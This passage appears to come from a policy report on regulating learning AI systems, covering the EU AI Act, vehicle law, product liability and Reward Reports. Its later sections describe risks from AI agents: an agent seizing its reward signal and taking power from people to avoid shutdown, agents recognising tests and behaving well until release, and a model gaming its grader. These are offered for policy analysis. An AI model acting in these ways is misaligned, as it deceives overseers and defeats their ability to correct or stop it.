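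The evidence on who bears the burden is mixed. In *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026), Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, says that the workers with the least power tend to be "testing grounds" for intrusive data collection. The garland maker and the factory workers fit that pattern. Meta's engineers do not, since the company wanted their data because it considered them so capable. More than 1,800 of them eventually signed the petition, and the data leak gave them a strong argument, whereas a factory packer has much less chance of getting a camera switched off.

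Little evidence so far supports the concern about city sensors, partly because learned control of power, water and traffic has progressed slowly outside simulators. Robotaxis could still bring street-level surveillance to cities, since the companies that run them already have thousands of moving cameras and police can request the footage.

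## What does the law require of a system that learns, and who is liable?

Product safety law mostly relies on checking a design before the product goes on sale. A lift manufacturer shows that a model meets the safety rules, and later lifts of that model match the one that passed. A learned system may soon change, because its developer can send it a retrained network, it can keep learning by itself, or the company using it can change its settings. The fault behind Waymo's school-bus recall, for example, came in a software release long after the company had started carrying passengers.

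Lawmakers therefore have to decide which changes need a new check, and who pays when a changed system injures someone.

### When does an update make a new product?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the broadest law on the subject. According to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, most regulators had published only voluntary guidelines at the time. The Act's definition of an AI system, quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* page, includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", the definition covers policies that are frozen before deployment as well as those that keep learning.

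The Act's main safety duties apply to *high-risk* systems. Some are high-risk because of their purpose, such as hiring staff or running critical infrastructure. Others are products that already need an outside safety assessment, or safety components of such products. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider, usually the developer, has to put it through a *conformity assessment*, which checks it against the Act's requirements.

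Article 43 of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a change is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose. CERRE is a think tank, and Apple and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the series that includes this paper.

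As an exception, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the original assessment must have covered them. In effect, a provider can obtain approval for a range of future behaviour.

CERRE illustrates the grey areas with a retailer that uses software to rank job applicants. Retraining the software on the latest twelve months of applications may change how accurately it ranks applicants from different groups, even though it looks like routine maintenance. Lowering the cut-off for the shortlist changes who gets an interview without altering the code or training data. Whether either change is substantial depends largely on whether it was anticipated in the original assessment, so companies have a reason to describe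 their plans as broadly as they can.

The test applies to the whole system. CERRE's list of changes that could matter includes new tools, new data sources and revised instructions to a language model. An agent that stores lessons in an external memory could therefore change in a legally important way even if its parameters stay the same.

The weak point is that the provider carries out the assessment itself for nearly all the listed purposes, with no outside body involved. It then writes the plan for future changes, decides whether the plan is adequate and judges whether each update fits it. Authorities can investigate later, but by then the update is in use.

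Checking each system separately can also miss problems in how systems interact. CERRE imagines a hospital where one program estimates each patient's surgical risk, a second uses that estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set alarm levels on the ward. The supplier of the first program retrains it, as its approved plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The other two programs now receive estimates unlike those they were tested on, so the ward alarm may get worse even though nobody has changed it.

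### Duties while the system is running

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override its output and halt it "in a safe state". The provider must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between the provider and the organisation using the system.

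Awareness is probably a weak remedy, because students in the flight simulations described earlier followed a faulty computer aid even though accurate gauges contradicted it. The duty to provide a safe stop is more useful because an inspector can test it and because it rules out designs that can only respond to trouble by stopping somewhere dangerous.

*Article 15*, on the European Commission's site, requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate feedback loops in which biased outputs could influence the system's later inputs, or to reduce them as far as possible. Suppose a power-grid controller wrongly learns that one substation is unreliable. It sends little power through that substation, so it never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

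Reinforcement learning depends on a feedback loop between actions and data, so the provider has to find which loops are harmful, for example by making the controller try the substation occasionally under safe conditions. Article 15 does not apply to social media recommenders, whose loops worry many researchers, because they are not on the high-risk list.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties would have started. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed high-risk purpose and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

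High-risk systems already on the market on those dates mostly stay exempt until their design changes significantly. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling more units of the same model under the exemption. This gives companies a reason to release early and then argue that retraining leaves the design unchanged. Regulators may find that argument hard to judge, because a system sold before the deadline has no earlier assessment under the Act to compare the retrained version with.

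The Omnibus also limits what counts as a safety component. It excludes software that only improves performance or convenience, but includes software whose failure would endanger health or safety. A policy that saves energy in an office is probably excluded, though the same policy could count as a safety component in a hospital's operating theatres.

### Cars and machines have their own rules

Most of the AI Act does not bind a robotaxi maker directly, because the Act leaves road vehicles to vehicle law. But when the European Commission writes new vehicle rules, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. The Omnibus added an article that lets member states allow road tests of these vehicles under a plan agreed with the authorities.

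European vehicle approval relies heavily on United Nations regulations. Regulation 156 covers software updates. It requires a manufacturer to have a certified process for managing its software, to check before each release whether the update affects anything the approval authority examined, and to return to the authority if it does. Regulation 157 covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed a broader text on automated driving, which relies on a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a vehicle is safe enough for a particular use.

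Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a more demanding standard than the usual comparison with average drivers. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and regulators can fine the company or suspend its authorisation. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. As Waymo's crash comparison showed, nobody has good mileage figures for careful drivers, so regulators will need other evidence, such as tests of particular situations.

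Robots outside the vehicle rules often fall under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027. It contains requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour":

- The manufacturer's risk assessment has to include foreseeable changes in how the machine behaves.
- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It has to record safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the records for a year.
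- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

The limit on task and movement space suits a learning system particularly well because it applies however the policy later changes. It works like a legally required runtime check. It is easier to apply to a robot arm inside a fence than to a delivery robot on a pavement, where the permitted space is full of people. It is also unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a policy that learned in a simulator and has not changed since.

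The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group as vehicles, so the AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the basic safety requirements still apply, but standards for AI in machinery are not yet available. Until they are, manufacturers and assessors will have to work out for themselves what counts as enough evidence for a learned controller.

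### Approving changes before they happen

The most developed scheme for approving changes in advance comes from American medical device regulation. A company that significantly changes a device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device, and the agency published final guidance on these plans for AI software two years later.

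Consider an invented insulin pump whose learned policy decides each dose. The process would work like this:

1. The company lists the specific changes it expects to make, such as retraining the policy to work with a new glucose sensor.
2. For each change, it describes where the data will come from, how it will retrain the policy, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will release the update and inform users.
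3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the tests will control the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the pump. If it authorises the pump, it authorises the plan too.
5. When the new sensor arrives, the company retrains the policy, runs the promised tests and keeps the records. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application.
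6. If the company wants a change outside the plan, such as treating a different disease, it generally has to apply again.

The plan depends on its tests, which can miss a gradual decline. Suppose the plan allows each version to keep patients' glucose in the safe range up to 1% less often than the previous version. Ten updates could then reduce the time in range by almost 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰) without failing a test. The company can prevent this by also comparing every version with the original.

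Frequent updates also give a bad version more chances to pass by luck. If a test wrongly passes 5% of bad versions and a company submits 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Change control plans therefore suit a device with a few carefully tested updates a year much better than a service like Cursor Tab, which can update every two hours.

The FDA's scheme resembles the European exception for planned learning, but an outside regulator reviews the plan before the device goes on sale. This is a big advantage over letting most providers assess themselves. The review takes time and expert staff, which may be worthwhile for an insulin pump but excessive for software that sorts invoices.

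A careful regulator would probably treat any change to a system's reward function as outside the plan because, unlike retraining on new data, it changes the system's aim and can alter its behaviour in every situation. For example, the delivery robot in the first section switched to a dangerous route when its designers used a crash penalty of 10 instead of 20.

### Recalls, driving tests and notices in the United States

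In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and regulators do not approve a design before it goes on sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights but not the decisions driving software makes. If a car has a safety defect, the manufacturer must recall it, which for a robotaxi can simply mean updating the software.

Recalls suit learned systems in one respect, because the law focuses on whether the car is unsafe rather than how it became unsafe. But a recall comes only after someone finds the fault. Waymo's recalls also showed that outsiders struggle to judge whether an update has fixed a problem or only the cases the developer tested.

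In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) announced a plan to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars, with tests to measure them. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that the agency hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. NHTSA will keep using recalls for individual faults. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle passes the tests.

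If NHTSA publishes every test scenario, developers can train on exactly those scenarios, and a good result will be weak evidence of how a system handles slightly different ones. Training the Go program KataGo against known attacks had the same limitation. NHTSA could instead publish the skills and pass marks but keep some scenarios secret, or generate new arrangements of cones and school buses for each test. Manufacturers would know a little less about the test in advance, but the public would get better evidence of how the system drives.

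California police could previously ticket only human drivers, so an officer who saw a robotaxi make an illegal turn had nobody to cite. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of AV noncompliance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then reviews the incident and decides what the company has to fix. If the company can't fix the problem or keeps breaking the rules, the DMV can restrict or suspend its permit.

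This suits a fleet that shares one policy. A fine for one car would mean little to a large company, but a correction can change how every car drives. The notices could also reveal a pattern across cities, provided officers see and report the violations.

The new rules also address the failures seen during the San Francisco power cut. Besides the 30-second limit on answering emergency workers, they let emergency officials order a company to direct its cars out of an area within two minutes. Companies must also report immobilised cars. The DMV can limit a fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather it drives in, without shutting it down.

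Before applying for a permit to deploy, a company must complete 50,000 or 500,000 test miles, depending on the vehicle's weight. These distances are too short to establish that a car is safe. If a car had no injury crashes, its true rate would probably be below 60 per million miles after 50,000 miles of testing, and below 6 after 500,000. Both limits are above the human rate in Waymo's comparison, which was 3.77. The requirement can reveal a system that is clearly not ready, but the DMV's power to impose restrictions afterwards matters more.

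### A delivery robot injures someone

Suppose an American company makes delivery robots, and an importer sells one to a European supermarket chain in February 2027. In May the manufacturer sends an update with a policy retrained using a bigger penalty for late deliveries, and the robot now passes pedestrians at 30 centimetres instead of a metre. It knocks over a woman named Lena, who breaks her wrist. The fall also destroys her phone and a laptop that she uses only for work.

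The EU's new liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product. It covers products sold or first used after 8 December 2026, and member states have to put it into national law by 9 December. Lena can claim for her injury and her phone, but not for the laptop, because the directive excludes property used only for work.

The claimant has to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She does not have to show that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its release.

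Lena can claim against the manufacturer. Because that company is outside the EU, she can also claim against the importer and avoid pursuing a case in America. The supermarket is not automatically liable under the directive, although she could sue it under ordinary national law if, for example, its staff had ignored complaints about close passes. The Commission proposed separate rules for fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew them in 2025.

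Her main difficulty is evidence, since the training records and driving logs belong to the manufacturer. The directive deals with this in several steps:

1. Lena presents enough facts to make her claim plausible. A video of the accident and reports that the robots began passing closer after the update might do.
2. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of the update. It can protect trade secrets, and it can require the company to present the evidence in a form that people can understand. A file of a billion parameters would not help her much.
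3. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It also does so if Lena shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
4. If the evidence is too technical for her to prove the case without excessive difficulty, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.
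5. The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

These rules help Lena most if the records exist, because a court can order a company to hand over only evidence that it has. The Machinery Regulation sets a one-year limit on keeping safety records, but an injured person has three years to start a claim. Lena's lawyer should ask for the logs early, since they may be gone by the time she sues.

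### Can the manufacturer blame the update?

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. The directive removes this defence for software and updates within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. The manufacturer can therefore be liable for supplying an unsafe update or for failing to supply one needed for safety.

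Small differences in the story can change who is liable:

| What caused the injury | Who is probably liable under the directive |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer's update made the robot pass too close | The manufacturer and the importer |
| The robot learned to pass closer from its own deliveries, as its design allowed | The manufacturer and the importer |
| The manufacturer never sent an update needed to keep the robot safe | The manufacturer and the importer |
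| A supplier's defective vision software, built into the robot by the manufacturer, failed to detect Lena | The supplier, as well as the manufacturer and the importer |
| The supermarket substantially changed the robot without the manufacturer's consent | The supermarket, which the law then treats as a manufacturer |

The manufacturer has a stronger defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. This is an objective test, so the company's own ignorance is not enough. New knowledge can count against the manufacturer for as long as it controls the product. Lena's lawyers could argue that a search of simulated pavements would have found the close passes, and courts will have to decide how much searching to expect. Countries can also remove this defence, within limits.

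If the manufacturer fixes the robot after the accident, the better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. This protection is sensible because companies might otherwise hesitate to improve safety. A court can still take a recall into account.

The date of sale could matter as much as the update. If the supermarket had bought the robot in November 2026, the EU's 1985 directive would still apply. The manufacturer could then argue that the defect did not exist when it sold the robot. Lena might reply that the update was substantial enough to create a new product, but she might not win. For years, people injured by robots running the same software could therefore have different rights depending on when the robots were sold.

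Britain has a simpler rule for self-driving cars. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim has the considerable advantage of not having to prove anything about the software. However, the rule covers only vehicles that the government has listed as self-driving and would not cover a pavement robot.

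### The same injury in America

In the United States, Lena's claim would depend mainly on state law. Gilbert and colleagues describe two main approaches. Under *strict liability*, a producer is responsible for harm its system causes, even if nobody intended it. Under *negligence*, designers are at fault only if they acted irresponsibly when they could have foreseen and prevented the harm.

A well-known American formula treats someone as negligent for leaving out a precaution if:

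B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that keeping a metre away from pedestrians would cost the robot company $10,000 a year in slower deliveries. If passing closer has a 20% chance each year of causing an injury, and the injury would be a $100,000 loss, the expected harm is $20,000 a year. This is more than the precaution would cost, so leaving it out would be negligent.

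A reward function contains a similar comparison, because its designers have to weigh lateness against collisions. If Lena could see the reward function's weights, she might be able to show that the company valued a few seconds too highly. In many states, someone who claims a design is defective must also show that a safer design was practical. The previous version of the policy, which kept a metre away, would be good evidence of that.

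Gilbert and colleagues suggest that Reward Reports, their proposed public documents on what a system optimises and why, could serve as "design receipts" in such cases. A report would include a log of changes and the alternatives designers rejected. But if reports are voluntary, a company that honestly records its doubts gives future claimants more evidence than a company that writes nothing. The proposal would work better if companies had to keep the records and courts could draw conclusions from missing ones.

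### Should the rules depend on how a system learned?

*Technological neutrality* is the principle that law should regulate what a product does, whatever technique its makers used. CERRE supports this principle and warns against letting numerical thresholds for substantial modifications undermine it.

The principle is most convincing for compensation. Lena has the same broken wrist whether the robot learned from rewards or followed hand-written rules, and she should not have to find out which in order to sue. A law that applied only to reinforcement learning would also be easy to avoid, because a developer could train a policy with rewards and then train a second network on examples of that policy's behaviour. Waymo's Driver learns from both rewards and examples. Regulators would have to examine a system's training to know whether the law applied.

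Gilbert and colleagues make the main argument for more specific rules. They think the risks of reinforcement learning come mostly from how designers specify the task, so checking outputs after release is not enough. A recommender with a long horizon could gradually change its users' tastes even if each recommendation looked harmless. An inspector who knew the reward and the horizon would know better what to look for.

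Neutral laws can also contain assumptions about people. Competition law mainly forbids companies from agreeing on prices, but the pricing programs in the simulations described earlier reached high prices without agreement or communication. A special rule about rewards would not have solved this either, because the programs' rewards were ordinary.

European law usually distinguishes systems by whether they change after release, not by how they learned beforehand. The AI Act has rules for systems that "continue to learn", and the Machinery Regulation has rules for "self-evolving" ones. These rules fit continual learning but can miss a fleet that learns through regular updates to a policy that is otherwise frozen.

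The Omnibus also sorts AI systems into technical categories, and the outside bodies that assess high-risk systems must specify which ones they are competent to examine. One category is "AI systems that learn from their environment", and another includes agentic AI. A technology-specific rule is useful here because an expert in medical images may know little about reward functions. The rule requires assessors to have suitable expertise without giving developers a reason to relabel their products.

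It is probably best to keep liability and safety standards technology-neutral and make documentation requirements more specific. The law could require companies to record the objective, the time horizon and the rejected alternatives for any high-risk system that optimises a score over time, however it was trained. Gilbert and colleagues intend Reward Reports for AI beyond reinforcement learning, since developers of other systems also choose what to optimise. Companies will object that their reward functions are trade secrets, but they could file the details confidentially with a regulator. For Lena's robot, the file would show when the manufacturer increased the penalty for lateness and whether it had checked how close the new policy came to pedestrians.

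## Should governments act before harm appears?

Lena can bring a claim against the robot company only after she has broken her wrist. Years earlier, a government could have required delivery robots to keep a minimum distance from pedestrians, but nobody would have known then how the robots behave on a crowded pavement, or whether anyone would buy them.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what people now call *Collingridge's dilemma*. While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course but can't foresee its effects. Once the effects are obvious, people have built businesses, habits and infrastructure around it, so changing it is slow and expensive. A city could easily have restricted cars in 1900, but few people then could have predicted smog or suburbs where people need a car to shop. Collingridge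 thought governments should prefer decisions that are easy to correct and keep looking for signs of error, rather than always act early.

Learned systems avoid part of the dilemma because a learned policy can stay easy to change long after release. Waymo, for example, replaced faulty software in thousands of cars within two weeks. It is harder to change what surrounds the policy, such as street layouts, a company's business model and users' viewing habits.

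### Preparing early

Whittlestone and colleagues recommended tracking progress in deep reinforcement learning and its uses, and working out what the technology means for existing standards and regulation, which tend to treat "AI" as one thing. They also wanted specialists to agree on what responsible development involves, including how reliable a system trained mostly in simulation should be before release.

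The purpose of the tracking was to notice uneven progress. It is a warning sign if companies start using the method in important places before researchers have solved the corresponding safety problems. For example, learned controllers might appear in energy or water systems without good evidence that they can resist an attack.

Waymo has thousands of robotaxis in service, and engineers still cannot verify how a learned policy will handle an unfamiliar row of traffic cones. But Waymo's cars also have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. When companies use a system they can't fully verify, governments have a reason to look more closely, but not proof that the system is dangerous.

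Technical progress can also be a reason to prepare. Whittlestone and colleagues expected that a breakthrough in safe exploration, or in matching rewards to human values, could make new applications spread very quickly. Each application would bring problems that the breakthrough hadn't solved.

In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a way to choose early warning signs, or *canaries*, of a major change. Experts list the milestones that might come before the change, then draw arrows from each milestone to the ones it would help bring about. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a good canary because reaching it brings several others closer. For warehouse robots, learning to grip unfamiliar objects might be a better canary than learning to climb stairs, because it could lead to unpacking, shelving and packing.

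The method relies on experts drawing the right diagram. Whittlestone and colleagues overlooked language models in 2021, so a diagram from that year could easily have led people to watch for the wrong warning signs. A warning also achieves nothing unless someone has decided beforehand how to respond. Still, preparation takes few resources, and if the technology stalls, the main loss is some researchers' time.

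### Four design choices and their risks

Gilbert and colleagues want more than preparation. They would make designers document their choices before release and keep the document up to date afterwards. They trace the risks of reinforcement learning to four choices:

| Design choice | What the designers decide | Linked risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping the horizon | How far ahead the agent plans | Inappropriate flow: information crosses boundaries that people rely on |
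| Defining rewards | What counts as success | Reward hacking |
| Pruning information | What the agent can observe and do | Regulatory capture: authorities adapt to the system instead of governing it |
| Training multiple agents | Whether agents learn alongside one another | Goodhart's law: a measure stops working once others respond to it |

A car with too short a planning horizon might brake hard just before every stop sign, while one with too long a horizon might crawl along to save fuel for congestion several miles ahead, frustrating the drivers behind it. Planning further ahead also requires more information, which creates a risk of inappropriate information flow. For example, a recommender that tries to predict when its users will lose interest needs to know much more about them than one that predicts only the next click.

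Gilbert and colleagues illustrate pruning with Tesla's decision to rely on cameras alone, while Waymo also used radar and laser sensors. Tesla argued that this made its engineering simpler and more reliable, but did not document how it changed the cars' behaviour, such as how closely they follow other vehicles. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge whether the decision was good for other road users.

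The example for multiple agents is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and shares briefly lost about a trillion dollars in value. Gilbert and colleagues want designers to show that such losses cannot spread beyond set limits, but they admit that current theory cannot predict how learning agents will respond to each other.

The links between choices and risks are looser than the table suggests, because a risk can depend on more than one choice. The recommender described earlier learned to make its users angrier only because it had both a reward for clicks and a long horizon. The list is still useful to an inspector, because someone made each choice and can explain why.

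### A Reward Report for a motorway exit

These explanations would go in a Reward Report. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) give a full example in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*. They imagine that Caltrans, California's transport agency, uses a learned policy to smooth stop-and-go traffic where a motorway meets Telegraph Avenue, near Oakland and Berkeley. Autonomous cars that sign up receive advice on speed and lane, and their steady driving smooths the traffic around them. The example draws on real simulation research, but the deployment and its consequences are invented.

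The report has six parts:

1. System details: who built the system, who runs it and whom to contact.
2. Optimisation intent: what the system is for, what its reward measures and how it has failed before. This part also lists things that officials monitor but do not reward, such as the longest time any vehicle spends in the area.
3. Institutional interface: who is affected and how they can object. Oakland and Berkeley can challenge the system's performance every six weeks.
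4. Implementation: the technical details, including the discount factor (0.999), the data and the retraining schedule.
5. Evaluation: how the designers tested the policy and what standard it has to meet, which here is the traffic before the system arrived.
6. System maintenance: when officials will revisit the report, which events force an early update, and a log of changes. A collision or a near miss would be grounds for an update.

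The reward at each moment is:

r = 25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × Σ max(1 − hᵢ, 0)

Here v is the traffic speed in metres per second, and 25 is the target, about 55 miles per hour. The last term penalises each autonomous car i whose gap to the vehicle in front, hᵢ, is less than one second.

Publishing the formula lets outsiders check the trade-offs. If ten autonomous cars drive almost bumper to bumper, with each gap close to zero, the penalty is 0.1 × 10 = 1, the same as for traffic moving 1 metre per second below the target speed. A collision reduces the agent's total reward far more, because it ends the simulation and the agent loses all its later rewards. The formula therefore strongly discourages crashes but does little to discourage near misses themselves. A city engineer could reasonably object to that, but nobody outside Waymo can make the same check on a Waymo car.

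In the imagined change log, the policy goes into service in January 2021. By February it performs worse than the simulator predicted, so the designers extend the stretch of road it plans for from 500 to 800 metres. In April, Caltrans reports that the system is holding up diesel vehicles near the exit. Officials start measuring diesel traffic but change nothing else, since there are no additional accidents or complaints from drivers. By June, diesel vehicles are avoiding the exit and driving through residential streets in Emeryville, a neighbouring city, whose residents complain about noise and pollution. Officials use the log to identify the cause and set up a task force.

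The log helped them find the cause quickly, but they had known about the diesel problem since April and had not acted on it. The people who suffered lived in a third city, which was not part of the regular meetings. A Reward Report can record a problem without giving anyone the power or motive to fix it, so it would work best alongside a duty to respond.

There is little evidence of adoption. The paper's other examples cover a film recommender, DeepMind's MuZero and Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. None is a company's own report on a system it runs, although Meta's team helped with the one on BlenderBot. That report was useful partly because it showed that Meta had not said how often it would retrain the chatbot and that its criteria for retraining were unclear.

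The closest legal equivalent is in the EU's AI Act, which will require technical documentation for high-risk systems to state what the systems are designed to optimise. Authorities will be able to see this documentation, but the public generally will not.

### Forbidding agents that nobody can safely test

Relying on disclosure means assuming that people can correct a system once they understand what is wrong with it. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt et al., 2024), a proposal published in *Science*, addresses systems that might prevent such correction. Its co-authors include Stuart Russell and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The proposal covers *long-term planning agents*, which choose plans by how well they serve a goal over a long horizon. Reinforcement learning agents with long horizons are the main example.

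Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained the argument in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. In outline:

1. A capable agent forms theories about what produces its reward. One theory is that reward comes from doing the task. Another is that it comes from the signal that delivers the reward, however that signal is produced.
2. If testing the second theory is cheap enough, a rational agent tests it and finds that controlling the signal pays better than doing the task.
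3. Once the agent controls the signal, its main remaining concern is that someone might take that control away. The risk never falls to zero, so the agent always has a reason to spend more resources on reducing it.
4. People are an obvious source of that risk. If the agent is able to take power from them, it probably will.

In an earlier article in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Marcus Hutter concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

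The third step depends heavily on the horizon. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step until someone switches it off, which happens with probability q per step. Its expected return is 1 / (1 − γ(1 − q)), where γ is the discount factor. If the agent could reduce q from 1% to 0.1% by stopping people from interfering, its return would rise from 9.2 to 9.9 with γ = 0.9, which may not be worth the effort. With γ = 0.999, it would rise from 91 to 500.

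Ordinary testing may not reveal this danger. A realistic test would have to give the agent a genuine opportunity to escape, which is too risky. If the opportunity is fake, an agent that recognises the test can behave well until its release. Cohen warns that such tests could work for years and then fail on the first agent that can recognise them.

Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. In the interview, Cohen suggested that regulators list dangerous capabilities and estimate how much computing power it would take to train an agent that has them. Systems trained with less would be exempt, as would systems that only imitate people. Export controls and treaties would extend the limits to other countries, and governments would relax the limits once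 researchers could show that such agents were safe.

Real agents may not behave like the one in the argument. Cohen accepts that the argument covers only some designs, and has described the language models of 2024 as mainly imitators of human text, with fairly weak reinforcement learning added. Anthropic's experiment with a reward-seeking model, described earlier, partly supports the argument. The model took harmful actions to satisfy a grader, which resembles the second step, but it showed no sign of the self-preservation expected from the third.

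Developers could also avoid the danger through design. Cohen has proposed an agent that works with one person in a sealed room and maximises only the rewards it receives before the door opens, so it would gain nothing from influencing the outside world. But it would be less useful to a business, so companies would probably not choose this design without a law that favoured it.

It is also difficult to define which systems the law should cover. Cohen concedes that a ban would cover some harmless systems and that computing power is a crude measure of danger. *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) rejects computing power as a poor proxy and proposes regulating agents by how autonomously they operate. As methods improve, a fixed limit on computing power also permits more capable systems every year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in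 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a broader disagreement about whether to regulate AI models or their uses. Regulating uses leaves developers free to experiment, while regulating models puts the burden on a few developers and leaves everyone else freer to use the models. Cohen's proposal requires regulating models, because a rule about use comes too late if the danger starts in the laboratory.

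American law could be an obstacle to early action. According to *Governing AI R&D* (2025), the main difficulty for a system of advance approval would be the limits on how agencies make rules. To restrict the publication of dangerous research, the government might have to convince a court that the research posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety, which is hard to prove about a system nobody has built.

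The testing problem is the most persuasive argument for acting before harm appears, because it applies to any agent with a reason to pass a test, whatever goal it pursues afterwards. It justifies strict precautions around the most capable agents. The case for a complete ban is weaker as long as nobody can say with much confidence which systems to ban.

### Limits agreed between laboratories

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a milder approach in which developers would agree on limits among themselves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

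A language model reads text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability p to each possible next token. Its score on a text of N tokens is:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(actual next token)

A lower score means better predictions. OpenAI measures it on text the model did not see in training. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that this text comes from the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's uncertainty was about equal to that of a choice between 2.7 equally likely tokens (e^0.99), and GPT-4's to that of a choice between 2.5.

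Small improvements in the score have come with large changes in ability. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, a model scoring about 0.76 began answering long-standing questions in mathematics one after another. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests, and thinks a surge of progress could begin as soon as 2027. Developers learn what a model can do only after building it, which is Collingridge's dilemma on a short timescale.

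Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, so later reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without improving its score. Mint's *Explained* lists this among the weaknesses Pachocki acknowledges, along with the difficulty of comparing companies that use different data. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, had similar scores. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, so a limit just below GPT-4's score would have done little to slow it.

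Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also objected that a limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. If they agreed not to go below 0.70, a laboratory that had reached 0.71 would soon break the agreement by working further on prediction, but not by spending the same money on reinforcement learning.

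This would be bad for safety, because reinforcement learning is when models can learn to cheat their graders. It would also be a case of Goodhart's law, with laboratories gaming a measure as agents do. Pachocki partly anticipated the problem by referring to "perplexity and other measurements" in the proposal. Those other measurements would have to include what a model can do after all its training, and the results could be unreliable if the model recognises tests.

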